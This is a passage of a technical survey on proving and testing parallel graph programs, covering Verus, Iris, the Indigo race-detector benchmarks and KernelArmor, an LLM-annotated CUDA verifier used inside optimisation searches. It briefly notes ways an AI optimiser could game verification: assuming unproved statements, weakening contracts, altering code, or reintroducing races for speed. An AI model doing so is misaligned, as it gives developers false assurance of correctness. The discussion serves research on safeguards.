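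2. Write it down as a state machine, and have Verus check it.
3. Write the real code, with ghost tokens that stand for parts of the abstract state.

For the counter, the abstract state could be the count and a yes-or-no entry for each thread. The only transition changes one thread's entry from "no" to "yes" and adds 1 to the count. The programmer proves once that this transition keeps the count equal to the number of "yes" entries. In the real code, one token represents the count and stays with the atomic variable, and each thread has a token for its own entry. To increment the count, a thread must present both tokens, and it gets them back with their new values. Threads cannot copy tokens, so no thread can make the transition twice.

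This separates the reasoning about the protocol from the reasoning about the code. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026), a collection of proof-repair tasks for AI agents, divides its tasks in the same way. Some require the ghost code that goes with an atomic operation, and others require the proof that a transition preserves the protocol's invariants. Agents may not assume a statement without proof, introduce an axiom, mark an existing function as trusted or weaken a contract, and a reader of a Verus proof should check for the same shortcuts.

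**Iris** is a general framework for separation logic inside Rocq. A person writes a script of proof steps, and Rocq's small core checks every inference. This takes more manual work, but users don't have to trust a large solver. The course notes *Atomic specifications* demonstrate the approach on a short Go library in which a lock protects an integer. The proof lets the library's users choose a property of the integer, which may include ghost state. That property serves as the counter's invariant, and the lock preserves it.

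RustBelt, published in 2018, uses Iris to explain why safe Rust has no data races. It gives each type a meaning in separation logic. A writable reference, for example, carries the whole permission for as long as it lasts. RustBelt then proves that the typing rules respect these meanings. The compiler cannot check that unsafe code in a library respects them, so a person has to prove that each of the library's functions satisfies the meaning of its type. Any safe program can then use the library without risking a data race or memory error. RustBelt covers a formal core of Rust and several important libraries, including versions of `Arc` and `Mutex`, but not the full language.

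The same method can support other tools. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) uses Iris to provide a foundation for the features that Verus adds to Rust's type system. This makes a mistake in Verus's rules less likely, but users still have to trust the Z3 solver and the Verus program that applies the rules.

### Proofs and relaxed atomics

Proofs that assume threads' steps interleave are valid for race-free programs that synchronise only with locks and sequentially consistent atomics, because of the C++ guarantee described in the first section. They may not be valid for programs that use relaxed atomics, as many fast graph programs do.

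In the proof of the flag example from the first section, the thread that stores the value puts its permission for the variable into the flag's invariant, and the other thread takes it out after reading that the flag is set. This is correct with release and acquire operations, but with relaxed ones the program has a data race on the variable. Amighi and colleagues treat every atomic operation as a memory fence, so their argument would allow the handover even with relaxed operations. The atomic counter avoids this problem because its invariant transfers no permission for ordinary memory apart from the counter itself.

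Şakar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Deductive Verification of Weak Memory Programs with View-based Protocols (extended version)*, extend VerCors to relaxed atomics. One of their test programs has two variables:

| Thread 0 | Thread 1 |
|---|---|
| `x = 2` | `y = 2` |
| `y = 1` | `x = 1` |
| `a = y` | `b = x` |

No interleaving ends with `a` and `b` both equal to 2, but relaxed atomics allow that result. The extension lists the writes that each thread can make to each variable. A read can then return a value from a write that the analysis has not yet reached in the other thread, and a final check discards combinations that the memory model forbids. Şakar and colleagues verified several examples from the literature automatically, whereas earlier logics for relaxed memory required proofs by hand. Those examples are much smaller than a working graph program.

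### Verified systems and what they cost

Small parallel programs can need little specification and little time to verify. VerCors' *Barrier with atomics* (2017) lists an example with 30 lines of code and 12 lines of specification, which took 38 seconds to check. Safari (2022) describes VerCors proofs of CUDA programs for prefix sums, which replace each element of an array with a running total. Programs often build the `start` array of a graph this way, from the number of neighbours of each vertex. The proofs show that the CUDA programs are memory-safe and race-free, and that the totals are right if the programs end.

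Larger concurrent systems have come mostly from Verus. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024), in *Verus*, report on a group of systems that includes two with heavily shared memory:

- A memory allocator, based on Microsoft's mimalloc, gives out and takes back blocks of memory. One thread can free a block that another thread allocated, so the allocator's own records are shared.
- A node replication library keeps a copy of a data structure near each group of processors. Threads record their changes in a shared log, and each copy replays the log. The copies have to look like a single structure to the programs that use them.

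The group also includes distributed systems, a page table for an operating system and a storage system that survives crashes. Together they have 6,100 lines of code and 31,000 lines of proof, or about five lines of proof per line of code. This average covers very different programs, so the figure for the concurrent ones alone may be higher or lower.

CortenMM, a memory manager for operating systems, shows that verified concurrent code can be fast. Memory managers usually maintain two descriptions of a program's memory, one for the software and one for the hardware, which must stay consistent. CortenMM has only one, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CortenMM*, credit this simpler design with making the proof possible. They verified the basic operations and the locking protocols. The design, rather than the proof, made CortenMM between 1.2 and 26 times as fast as Linux on real applications.

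Figures for human effort are rarer than line counts. In *Atmosphere*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) spent less than two and a half person-years on a 6,000-line operating-system kernel verified in Verus. About one and a half of those went into verification, or one person-year for roughly every 4,000 lines of code. They needed 3.32 lines of proof per line of code, and Verus checks the whole kernel in under 20 seconds on a laptop. These figures are a better guide to the effort Verus proofs take in general than to the effort of proving lock-free code.

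At these ratios, a 200-line parallel program would need roughly 700 to 1,000 lines of proof. That estimate may be too low for a program that an optimiser has already tuned. Gordon and colleagues (2025) point out that most verification projects write their code from scratch with the proof in mind, which tends to shorten the proof. Existing code may rely on tricks that are hard to verify. Few public projects use Verus's tools for concurrency, so Ribeiro and colleagues had to include Verus's own examples in their collection. The published ratios therefore come from a small group of specialists.

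In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook and colleagues cite a survey of 32 verified systems in use. Even the largest projects covered at most hundreds of thousands of lines of code and took dedicated teams of experts several person-years. Most of that work is finding the right invariants and annotations, which AI systems have started to take over. Checking a finished proof takes little work by comparison, and the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

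## How the tools perform on parallel graph algorithms

Measuring how many bugs a tool misses requires programs whose bugs are already known. Martin Burtscher's group at Texas State University makes such programs by planting bugs in correct graph code. Most of the measurements below come from the group's two collections, Indigo and Indigo3.

### Short programs with planted bugs

Liu, Azami and colleagues introduced the first collection in *The Indigo Program-Verification Microbenchmark Suite of Irregular Parallel Code Patterns* (2022). Its 1,720 programs are fragments rather than whole algorithms, and each follows one of six patterns that recur in graph code. They include "push", in which a thread writes to its vertex's neighbours, and "pull", in which it only reads them. The suite's generator plants races by replacing an atomic operation with a non-atomic one, removing a barrier, or putting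 a non-atomic comparison before an atomic update.

Liu and colleagues ran 254 of the OpenMP programs on 209 graphs, most of them tiny and none with more than 773 vertices. They used ThreadSanitizer and Archer, with 2 threads and then with 20:

| Tool and threads | Runs flagged, programs with a race | Runs flagged, programs without one |
|---|---|---|
| ThreadSanitizer, 2 | 53% | 22% |
| ThreadSanitizer, 20 | 65% | 31% |
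| Archer, 2 | 26% | 12% |
| Archer, 20 | 95% | 91% |

With 20 threads, Archer flagged 91% of the runs that had no race, so a report from it was almost no evidence of a race, even though its detection rate seems to be by far the best. The paper's conclusion compares 65% for ThreadSanitizer with 26% for Archer, but the first figure comes from 20 threads and the second from 2. On DataRaceBench, a collection of mostly regular programs, ThreadSanitizer detects 95% of the races and Archer 77.5%.

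The same kind of bug was much easier to find in some patterns than in others. With 20 threads, ThreadSanitizer caught 90% of the racy runs in the pattern that follows a chain of vertices and shortens it, 56% in the push pattern, which includes BFS, and 40% in the pattern where threads add vertices to a shared worklist. In the push pattern, more than half of its reports were for programs without a race.

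The team also tried CIVL, which combines model checking with symbolic execution, a method that treats the inputs as unknowns. CIVL raised no false alarms, but it found the bugs in only 18 of 146 faulty OpenMP programs and 64 of 274 faulty CUDA programs. Much of this shortfall was due to features that CIVL lacked. For instance, every OpenMP program with a missing atomic operation caused an internal error in CIVL. The low detection rate was therefore due more to the tool's incompleteness at the time than to the limits of its method.

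### Whole algorithms

Indigo3 contains complete programs for seven graph problems, including BFS, shortest paths and connected components. They are written in CUDA, OpenMP and parallel C, in many different styles: push or pull, for example, or looping over edges instead of vertices. Of the 41,790 programs, 2,516 are correct and 39,274 contain one or more of 15 types of bug. Several of these are easy mistakes to make in BFS:

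- **Guard.** The thread compares distances with a plain read and runs the atomic minimum only if the comparison succeeds. This is a tempting optimisation because it skips slow atomic operations, but the plain read is a data race.
- **Livelock.** Line 8 has `>=` in place of `>`. Once the distances are final, an edge on a shortest path still passes the test, so `updated` becomes true on every pass and the program never stops.
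- **Neighbour bounds.** Line 6 lacks the "- 1", the mistake described in the first section.
- **Workload.** The program divides ten vertices among four threads and rounds the share down to two. The threads process eight vertices and skip the rest.

Running every test would have taken many months, so Liu and colleagues ran subsets. Their 67 graphs were all 64 undirected graphs on four labelled vertices and three large graphs with up to 4.8 million vertices. In the table, a tool gets credit for a faulty program if it reported a race or memory error on at least one graph. The OpenMP figures cover 212 programs with one parallelism bug, 492 with one memory bug and 188 correct ones. The CUDA figures cover 544, 1,250 and 774 programs in the same three categories.

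| Tool | Language | Found: one parallelism bug | Found: one memory bug | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadSanitizer | OpenMP | 64% | 56% | 2.1% |
| Archer | OpenMP | 54% | 33% | 5.3% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | OpenMP | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| iGUARD | CUDA | 40% | 20% | 4.7% |
| Compute Sanitizer | CUDA | 10% | 61% | 0% |

The Indigo3 paper gives 59.9% for Archer on parallelism bugs, but its count of 115 out of 212 is 54%. A sixth tool, CIVL again, was too slow to include. The subsets also left out the workload bug, which causes neither a race nor a memory error, so detecting it would require checking the output.

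The parallelism scores are a little unfair to race detectors because they include livelocks, which are not data races. Without the livelock programs, ThreadSanitizer found 75% of the bugs, Archer 72% and iGUARD 47%. ThreadSanitizer and Archer may also run forever on a program with a livelock, so the tester has to set a time limit.

Programs with two bugs were easier to catch than programs with one. Compute Sanitizer flagged 85% of those with both a parallelism bug and a memory bug, although it doesn't look for races in global memory. According to Liu and colleagues, one reason is that a race can write a nonsensical value into a worklist, and the program then goes out of bounds when it uses that value as an index.

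The choice of graph also affected detection. ThreadSanitizer flagged 67% of the faulty programs on at least one graph, but only 35% of the individual runs. For parallelism bugs, its detection rate was 62% on graphs with at most three edges and 73% on larger ones. The CUDA tools did about equally well on small and large graphs.

Liu and colleagues confirmed the causes of the false alarms by rewriting the code until the reports stopped. ThreadSanitizer and Archer gave false alarms on OpenMP reductions, which combine the threads' results. iGUARD appears not to account for one kernel finishing before the next begins, so it can give a false report on a BFS that keeps old and new distances in two arrays and swaps them between kernels.

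ThreadSanitizer raised false alarms in 29% of runs on bug-free programs in the first suite, compared with 1.2% in Indigo3. The suites contain different programs, and the team also switched from gcc in 2022 to Clang in 2024. The switch could have contributed to the difference, because each compiler has its own OpenMP runtime library, which is a known source of false reports. A false-alarm rate measured with one setup may therefore be badly wrong for another.

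If one in five candidate programs has a parallelism bug, and ThreadSanitizer does as well on them as it did on Indigo3, a candidate it flags has an 88% chance of being faulty. A candidate it passes on all 67 graphs has an 8% chance, down from 20% before testing. This makes the tool useful for screening, but a pass is far from a guarantee of correctness. The estimate also assumes that real bugs resemble planted ones, but an optimiser that keeps only programs with correct outputs has already removed the bugs that are easy to detect.

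### When an optimiser changes the style

Detection rates depended on how a program was written as well as on its bug. These are the shares of faulty programs found, counting every type of bug in the tests:

| Tool | Change of style | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadSanitizer | Loop over vertices → loop over edges | 71% | 31% |
| iGUARD | Pull → push | 53% | 28% |
| iGUARD | Separate read and write → single atomic update | 34% | 8% |
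| iGUARD | Worklist without duplicates → with duplicates | 27% | 5% |

Some of these gaps may arise because each group has a different mix of bugs. iGUARD, for instance, isn't built to find memory errors, so it will score lower on a group with many of them. But the differences are large, and optimisers make these kinds of change. If an AI system rewrites a vertex loop as an edge loop, a clean ThreadSanitizer run may be weaker evidence for the new version than for the old one.

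### Newer GPU detectors on the same patterns

Detectors have improved since these tests. iGUARD stores only the last writer and last accessor of each location, so a later read can erase the evidence of an earlier one. *HiRace* (Jacobson, Burtscher and Gopalakrishnan, 2024) presents a detector that instead summarises each location's whole history as one of 25 states, which fits in an eight-byte record with the last thread's details.

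The team generated 580 CUDA programs from the first Indigo suite, 346 of them with races. They also tried a plain output test, comparing each program's result with that of a sequential version. Two years later, Stephenson and colleagues ran SuperCollider on 446 programs from the same source, 266 of them racy, and counted a race if any of five runs found it. Here are the results on two of the six graphs:

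| Method | Races found, 200 vertices and 400 edges | Races found, 5 vertices and 5 edges |
|---|---|---|
| HiRace | 346 of 346 (100%) | 182 of 346 (53%) |
| SuperCollider | 247 of 266 (93%) | 60 of 266 (23%) |
| Output comparison | 301 of 346 (87%) | 44 of 346 (13%) |
| iGUARD | 298 of 346 (86%) | 118 of 346 (34%) |
| Compute Sanitizer | 92 of 346 (27%) | 92 of 346 (27%) |

The output test caught slightly more racy programs than iGUARD on the larger graph. Many planted races are blatant, and hundreds of GPU threads updating one location without atomics will usually make the answer wrong. But the test missed the 45 racy programs that gave the right answer, all of which HiRace flagged. Those are the programs that matter for AI-written code, because an optimiser that checks outputs would have kept them.

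Every method except Compute Sanitizer did much worse on five-vertex graphs. Jacobson and colleagues explain that if each vertex gets one thread, a tiny graph may occupy only one block, which rules out races between blocks. This limits the earlier case for small tests, because a five-vertex graph shortens the search through schedules but may never run the code that contains the race on a GPU.

Burtscher helped to create both HiRace and Indigo, the suite on which HiRace got its perfect score. Indigo's programs synchronise mainly through barriers and atomics, which HiRace was designed to handle. HiRace has no new method for programs that build their own locks. Still, it found a race that Indigo's makers had not planted deliberately, so even labelled programs can contain unrecorded faults.

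The two teams disagree about iGUARD's false alarms. Jacobson and colleagues saw none on these programs, while Stephenson and colleagues report many. For the 200-vertex graph, the Stephenson team's table lists 366 detections and 8 misses, although only 266 programs had races. If the 366 include false alarms, iGUARD wrongly flagged 108 of the 180 race-free programs. The teams used different graphics cards and different selections of programs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

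SuperCollider also found 16 races in Gunrock, a GPU graph library in real use. With the shortest delays, 15 of them appeared in all five runs.

Static tools don't depend on the input graph. Nayak and colleagues built HGRD, a static detector that analyses the CPU code as well as the kernel it launches. From the CPU code, it can determine, for example, that a matrix is always square or that a kernel always runs with a single block. Their 22 test programs include three racy ones from Indigo. iGUARD flagged none, and GKLEE, which combines symbolic execution with ordinary runs, flagged one. GPUVerify, FaialAA (a version of Faial) and HGRD flagged all three.

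Across all 22 programs, 35 of GPUVerify's 44 reports were false, while HGRD raised no false alarms. But none of the race-free programs came from Indigo, so the comparison doesn't show whether HGRD would raise false alarms on a correct graph program. A static tool analysing BFS lacks information about which vertices the edge list contains, because the CPU code rarely shows this, though it may fix the number of vertices.

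### Whether graph programs need races to be fast

An optimiser rewarded for speed would keep putting races back into graph programs if removing them made the programs much slower. The race-removal study by Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, measured how removing races affects speed. Of the six programs they examined, the one for shortest paths between all pairs of vertices had no races, because it works through a matrix in a regular pattern. In the other five, they replaced the racy accesses with relaxed atomic loads and stores.

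Making memory accesses atomic sometimes took extra work. The independent set program stores each vertex's status in a single byte, and CUDA has no atomic load for single bytes. The new version atomically loads the four bytes that include the status and extracts the right one. To set the byte to zero, it runs an atomic AND on all four bytes that leaves the other three unchanged.

Liu and colleagues timed the programs on four NVIDIA GPUs: a Titan V, an RTX 2070 Super, an A100 and an RTX 4090. They ran each program nine times per graph, on 17 undirected graphs or, for strongly connected components, 10 directed ones. The ranges below cover the averages on the four GPUs:

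| Program | Speed after removing the races |
|---|---|
| Maximal independent set | 5–11% faster |
| Graph colouring, minimum spanning tree | 0–8% slower |
| Connected components, strongly connected components | 1.1–2.2 times slower |

The results varied more between individual graphs. On the Titan V, the race-free independent set program ran at 0.91 to 2.05 times its original speed, and the connected components program at 0.47 to 0.99 times. On the 2070 Super, however, the connected components program ran more than twice as fast as the original on one graph.

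The connected components program slowed down because of how it finds the vertex that represents each component. It follows a chain of pointers, shortening it as it goes. In the racy version, the pointer accesses were plain ones that could often use the small, fast cache next to each processor. The algorithm still works when it reads old values, because the updates only move in one direction. The atomic version performs an atomic read and write at every jump, and the team's profiling showed far fewer hits in that cache.

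The independent set program probably sped up because atomic accesses let decisions spread faster between threads. Each thread keeps checking its vertex's neighbours until it can decide about that vertex. With plain accesses, the compiler may delay making a decision visible to other threads, and atomic accesses prevent this.

Fast programs therefore do not always need races. Reintroducing them would gain an optimiser almost nothing in graph colouring, but could make a connected components program up to about twice as fast, which is more than most optimisations achieve. The incentive may also be growing, because Liu and colleagues found that the extra synchronisation slowed programs more on recent GPUs than on older ones.

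The claim that the modified programs are race-free is based on iGUARD, Compute Sanitizer and a manual reading of the code. The two tools missed many planted races, so a race may remain, though the team replaced every access to shared data that it had identified, whether or not a tool had flagged it. The modified programs are public in Burtscher's *ECL Suite*, so others can check them with newer detectors.

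### Graph algorithms with proofs

A few parallel graph algorithms have full correctness proofs. The closest of these to BFS is Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths when edges have different lengths. Like the ten-line BFS, it sweeps over the graph repeatedly and lowers any distance it can improve. *Automated Verification of the Parallel Bellman–Ford Algorithm* (Safari, Oortwijn and Huisman, 2021) uses VerCors to prove that an unoptimised GPU version has no data races or memory errors and computes the right distances. The algorithm takes a few dozen lines and the annotations take several hundred. The researchers said the main difficulty was finding suitable invariants about the graph.

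A year earlier, Oortwijn, Huisman and colleagues had used VerCors to verify a parallel graph algorithm in *Automated Verification of Parallel Nested DFS*. Nested depth-first search looks for a certain kind of cycle in a graph, and model checkers use it to find infinite runs that violate a specification. In the parallel version, each thread runs its own search but shares some of the marks it puts on nodes, so that other threads can skip parts of the graph. The team proved that the algorithm reports such a cycle exactly when one exists. They then adapted the proof to several optimised variants, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a proof up to date as the code changes.

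Sergey, Nanevski and Banerjee verified a concurrent spanning tree program in *Mechanized Verification of Fine-grained Concurrent Programs* (2015), using a separation logic built inside Coq. Each vertex in their graphs has at most two outgoing edges. A thread marks a vertex with an atomic operation, then starts two more threads, one for each edge. If another thread has already marked the vertex at the far end of an edge, the program deletes that edge. The proof shows that the remaining edges form a tree that reaches every vertex. In *Verifying Concurrent Graph Algorithms* (2016), Raad, Hobor and colleagues proved a similar program correct, along with programs for graph copying and a parallel version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. They wrote those proofs without a proof checker.

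All these proofs assume that threads simply interleave, so they would not apply directly to the race-free GPU programs in the speed study, which use relaxed atomics. The spanning tree program also differs greatly from fast graph code, which stores its edges in arrays and divides them among a fixed set of threads. The spanning tree program starts two threads per vertex, which would be very slow on a large graph.

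### What a proof of the ten-line BFS needs

For BFS with atomic loads and stores, the main argument is short. It assumes a valid graph and that `INF + 1` does not overflow, and it rests on two facts:

1. Whenever `dist[v]` is finite, the graph has a route of exactly `dist[v]` edges from the source to `v`.
2. When a pass ends with `updated` still false, no edge can improve any distance.

The first fact is true at the start because only the source has a finite distance, which is 0. After that, a thread writes d + 1 to `dist[n]` only if it has read d from `dist[v]` and the graph has an edge from `v` to `n`. Adding that edge to the route of length d gives a route of length d + 1. Another thread may have changed `dist[v]` in the meantime, but the route is still in the graph, so even a stale write keeps the first fact true.

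The second fact holds because each thread that lowers a distance also sets `updated` to true. If the flag is false at the end of a pass, no thread wrote a distance during that pass, so every comparison on line 8 used the final values and failed.

The first fact means that no distance is too low. The second rules out distances that are too high, by the same reasoning as for the output checker in the section on testing. The program also stops, because no distance can fall below zero and any distance that a thread writes during a pass ends that pass lower than it began, for the reason given in the first section.

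The verifier also needs permissions. Each thread gets a fraction of the permission for `start` and `edges`, which it only reads. The full permissions for `dist` and `updated` go into an invariant, as with the shared counter in the previous section. With plain accesses instead of atomic ones, the proof fails at line 8 because the thread has no permission to read `dist[n]`.

A proof of this that a verifier could check would still be much longer, because it would have to include definitions of routes and valid graphs, and small lemmas about both. But the argument does not depend on the number of vertices or threads.

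### How the costs grow

A race detector adds work to each memory access, so its cost rises with the length of the run. Take a graph with ten million vertices and 100 million edges, stored in four-byte numbers. The edge list occupies 400 MB, and `start` and `dist` occupy 40 MB each, for a total of 480 MB. Suppose that BFS takes one second on this graph without a detector. The documented overheads give the following estimates:

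| Tool | Typical time | Time at the worst measured slowdown | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadSanitizer (CPU) | 5–15 s | No figure | 1.9–4.3 GB |
| iGUARD | 6 s | 117 min | 1.9 GB |
| Compute Sanitizer | 4 s | 32 min | No figure |
| HiRace | 3 s | 31 min | 1.0 GB |
| SuperCollider | 1.5 s | 7 min | About 0.1 GB |

The ThreadSanitizer row uses LLVM's general figures, though ThreadSanitizer's newer runtime may need less memory. The GPU times come from Stephenson and colleagues' tests of Indigo programs on 11 large graphs. In those tests, iGUARD failed to finish 3% of its runs within four hours. The memory figures assume that iGUARD keeps 16 bytes of records for each four-byte number and HiRace keeps eight. SuperCollider keeps no such records, and its figure is the average from seven Gunrock programs. Slowdowns vary widely between programs. Jacobson and colleagues measured an average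 slowdown of 7.5 times for HiRace, more than twice the figure used here.

All of this fits on an ordinary server or a large graphics card. A graph with twice as many vertices and edges needs about twice the memory. Running time also depends on the graph's shape, because BFS needs roughly as many passes as there are steps to the farthest vertex. The 4.8-million-vertex social network in the Indigo3 tests is at most 21 steps across, while a road map of New York with 264,346 vertices is 721 steps across.

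Exploring schedules on the same graph is impractical. If 64 threads each set `updated` once in a pass, those writes alone can occur in 64! orders, or about 10^89. Limiting preemptions reduces the number of schedules, but not enough. If two threads share the ten million vertices and each vertex takes just one step, the formula from the section on exploring schedules gives up to 60 million runs with exactly one preemption. At one second per run, 60 million runs would take almost two years. Schedule exploration is therefore practical only on tiny graphs, despite their weaknesses.

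Static analysis and proof take the same time whether the graph has five vertices or ten million. On Nayak and colleagues' programs, GPUVerify took between 1 and 90 seconds and HGRD at most five minutes. Symbolic execution can be far slower, and GKLEE had not finished analysing some of the programs after a day.

The effort of a proof grows instead with the number of techniques the code uses. If BFS keeps a worklist to skip inactive vertices, the proof needs a new invariant stating that every vertex whose distance has fallen since its neighbours were last checked is on the list. If BFS can also switch to pulling distances from neighbours, as ParEVO's version does, the proof must show that the reversed copy of the graph has exactly the same edges. Tuned programs combine several such techniques, and the person or system writing the proof has to find an invariant for each one.

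Given these times, an optimiser with 100 candidates could screen them with ThreadSanitizer before attempting a proof. Five runs of each candidate on the ten-million-vertex graph would take between 42 minutes and about two hours, and would eliminate many of those with data races. Only the fastest remaining candidate would then need a proof. If the proof exposed a fault, the optimiser would move on to the next fastest.

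## Proofs written by AI, and their use inside optimisation

A person can take weeks to write a proof for an optimiser's fastest candidate, which is too slow for use during optimisation. A language model can write one in minutes, and it doesn't have to be reliable, because a verifier such as VerCors checks the proof. If the model gets a loop invariant or a permission wrong, the proof fails and the model can try again. But the verifier doesn't check whether the model has changed the program, or whether the proved claim is the one that people wanted, so these systems need separate safeguards against both problems.

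### How KernelArmor annotates a kernel

KernelArmor, which Chatterjee and colleagues built at NVIDIA and Stanford, tries to prove that a CUDA kernel has no memory errors or data races. It works in five steps:

1. A conventional program scans the code for features that the verifier doesn't support, and translates the rest into a form that VerCors accepts.
2. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, adds preconditions, postconditions, loop invariants and barrier contracts as comments. If the CPU code that launches the kernel is available, the model also reads that to find the array sizes and thread counts.
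3. An integrity check removes the annotations and compares the remaining code with the output of step 1. The two must match byte for byte.
4. VerCors tries to prove that the annotated kernel is safe.
5. If the proof fails, the model uses the error message to revise its annotations, and steps 3 and 4 run again.

In the main tests, the model had up to 12 attempts per program. KernelArmor then gave a verdict of "verified", "potential bug" or "inconclusive".

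The annotations can expose a bug as well as prove its absence. The section on sanitisers described an AI-optimised kernel that copies entries out of a cache and then clears them. The kernel has a race if the input lists a cache position twice. Just before the first read, KernelArmor inserted a claim that matching threads in two blocks use different positions. VerCors rejected the claim because nothing in the code prevents a repeated position.

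Fast kernels also use hardware features that VerCors did not support, so Chatterjee and colleagues extended it and its supporting tools by about 20,600 lines. One extension handles asynchronous copies, in which a thread starts a transfer between two kinds of memory and continues with other work. In the proof, the pending copy holds the permissions for both buffers until the thread has waited for it to finish. If the thread reads the destination before then, the proof fails because the thread lacks the permission.

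The model works from a handbook of annotation patterns, and KernelArmor adds a new pattern only after a proof that uses it has succeeded. In a test, KernelArmor reached a verdict on all six kernels with the handbook and on four without it. It labelled one matrix multiplication "verified" with the handbook and "potential bug" without it. Both verdicts could be right if the model wrote different preconditions in the two runs, because a kernel can be safe for ordinary matrices and fail on enormous ones. A "verified" verdict is therefore hard to interpret without reading the preconditions.

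### Verdicts on 740 programs

Chatterjee and colleagues ran KernelArmor on 740 programs containing 1,370 kernels. Most came from KernelBench, a benchmark in which AI systems write kernels for standard machine-learning operations. The rest were a set of production-grade kernels and kernels for SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark based on current AI workloads.

| Collection | Programs | Verified | Potential bug | Inconclusive |
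|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 648 | 48 | 540 | 60 |
| SOL-ExecBench | 64 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Production-grade CUDA | 28 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 740 | 84 | 582 | 74 |

KernelArmor found a potential bug in 79% of the programs, but that figure includes bugs other than data races. The main finding was an integer overflow in 311 programs, a misaligned memory access in 175, and a data race, null access or invalid pointer in the remaining 96. Each program is counted only under its main finding, so one counted as an overflow could also contain a race.

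A typical overflow occurs in a kernel that shrinks images by keeping the largest value in each region. The code computes `b * C + c`, where `b` is the image's index in the batch, `C` the number of channels and `c` the current channel. It converts the result to 64 bits only after doing the arithmetic in 32 bits, so the multiplication can overflow first. With `b` at 65,536 and `C` at 32,768, the product is 2^31, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer.

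KernelArmor supplied those values as a counterexample, and it gives one for every potential bug. Even with one pixel per image, this input would occupy about 8.6 GB. It would fit on a large graphics card, but a user who never processes more than a thousand images at once could reasonably ignore the report.

The model's share of the work cost an estimated $3.58 per program. Annotation and verification together took about 24 minutes per program on KernelBench and 11 minutes on SOL-ExecBench. The KernelBench average was higher largely because 60 programs still had no proof after all 12 attempts.

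The planted races in cuHadron give a better idea of how well KernelArmor finds races. It found all 14 that occur within one kernel launch and verified all four race-free controls. It found none of the nine that involve another kernel, another GPU or the CPU, because it analyses one launch at a time.

### Proofs of safety and proofs of output

KernelArmor's predecessor, *ProofWright*, also has a language model annotate kernels for VerCors. It verified memory safety and race freedom for 74% of 100 simpler KernelBench kernels, taking about three minutes each on average. KernelArmor later verified 89% of the same kernels and reported potential overflows in another 10%. ProofWright supports none of the 1,370 newer kernels.

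*ProofWright* also prints a kernel that passed repeated tests despite a race. GPT-4.1 wrote it to apply a formula to every element of an array. Each thread handles four elements, and one thread in each block then helps with any left over. According to the paper, threads from several blocks can write to the same leftover element if the array's length isn't a multiple of four. In the printed code, however, this can happen only if a block has one or two threads, because at most three elements are left over and each block starts a full block's width after the previous one. A precondition requiring at least three threads per block would make the kernel race-free, and GPU blocks usually have far more.

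A safe kernel can still compute the wrong result, so ProofWright also tries to prove, in Rocq, that a kernel computes the same function as the original program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It succeeded for 14 of the 100 problems, and all 14 were operations that treat each element separately.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe KuiperBench as a set of implementations of all 100 problems, written by agents in Kuiper. Kuiper is a system for building GPU programs together with proofs that they are safe and produce correct output, rather than annotating finished CUDA code.

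### Putting the verifier inside the search

The previous section ended with a plan to prove only the fastest candidate, and to move on to the next fastest if the proof exposed a fault. Chatterjee and colleagues compared a very similar plan with running the verifier during the search.

A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had to replace a PyTorch operation with a CUDA kernel and speed it up over eight rounds. In the ungated arm of the experiment, the search kept the fastest kernel whose output matched PyTorch's. In the gated arm, any kernel that would have become the new best also had to pass KernelArmor. If it failed, the agent received the reason and, for a potential bug, the place in the code. There were 11 tasks and seven independent searches per task, so each arm had 77 searches. The table gives the median speed relative to PyTorch for six of the tasks:

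| Task | Ungated | Gated | Ungated winners that KernelArmor could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU | 21.16× | 21.53× | 0 of 7 |
| GELU | 9.30× | 9.30× | 5 of 7 |
| Layer normalisation | 8.31× | 8.28× | 0 of 7 |
| Max pooling | 2.81× | 2.62× | 0 of 7 |
| ReLU | 1.04× | 1.04× | 6 of 7 |
| Argmax | 0.91× | 0.89× | 0 of 7 |

All 77 gated searches ended with a verified kernel. Averaged over the 11 tasks, these kernels ran at 99% of the speed of the ungated ones. KernelArmor could verify only 12 of the 77 winning kernels from the ungated searches. Eleven of those 12 were for ReLU and GELU, which apply one formula to each element separately.

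Proof worked badly when it was left until after the search. When Chatterjee and colleagues kept only the verified kernels from the ungated searches, 46 of the 77 searches had none left. The surviving kernels were often slow ones from early rounds. For layer normalisation, they were 1.74 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with about 8.3 times for kernels from the gated searches.

The gated searches did better because the agent could repair a fast kernel as soon as KernelArmor rejected it. In one case, a kernel was 6.4 times as fast as PyTorch, but KernelArmor rejected it because a product of two sizes could overflow for a batch of 2^27 items. The agent kept the design, and its next version passed. Other repairs included using 64-bit arithmetic and adding a slower path for misaligned data. None of them had a measurable effect on speed.

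Some of the faults in the ungated winners could easily matter in practice. One layer normalisation kernel wrote outside its shared memory when the batch had 257 items. Testing missed this because none of the winners' faults occur at the sizes the benchmark uses.

The experiment behind the 99% figure doesn't separate the effect of the verifier from the effect of asking for safe code, because the gated agent was also told to produce kernels that are safe on every input the surrounding CPU code accepts.

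The figure also followed a change to those instructions. In early trials on two tasks, the gated agent avoided cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of fast matrix routines, because it wrongly assumed that the verifier couldn't handle calls to it. Its kernels were only 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 19 to 21 times without the gate. One added sentence, which told the agent that KernelArmor checks such calls against contracts, removed the gap. If the earlier results for those two tasks had stood, the average across all 11 would have been about 66% instead of 99%. (The contracts assume that cuBLAS itself is correct.)

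In 13 searches, the gate rejected a kernel more than 1% faster than the final one. In four of these searches, the fastest rejected kernel had a potential bug. In the other nine, KernelArmor's result was inconclusive or it didn't support a library setting, so the kernel may have been safe. The median check took 12 minutes, and the median search used 1.45 hours of its six-hour budget on checks.

The main caveat for parallel code in general is that Chatterjee and colleagues list overflows, misaligned accesses, missing size checks, invalid pointers and an out-of-bounds write in the ungated winners, but no data races. The experiment therefore shows that making arithmetic and indexing safe reduces performance only slightly, but it gives little evidence of how much restoring missing synchronisation would reduce it.

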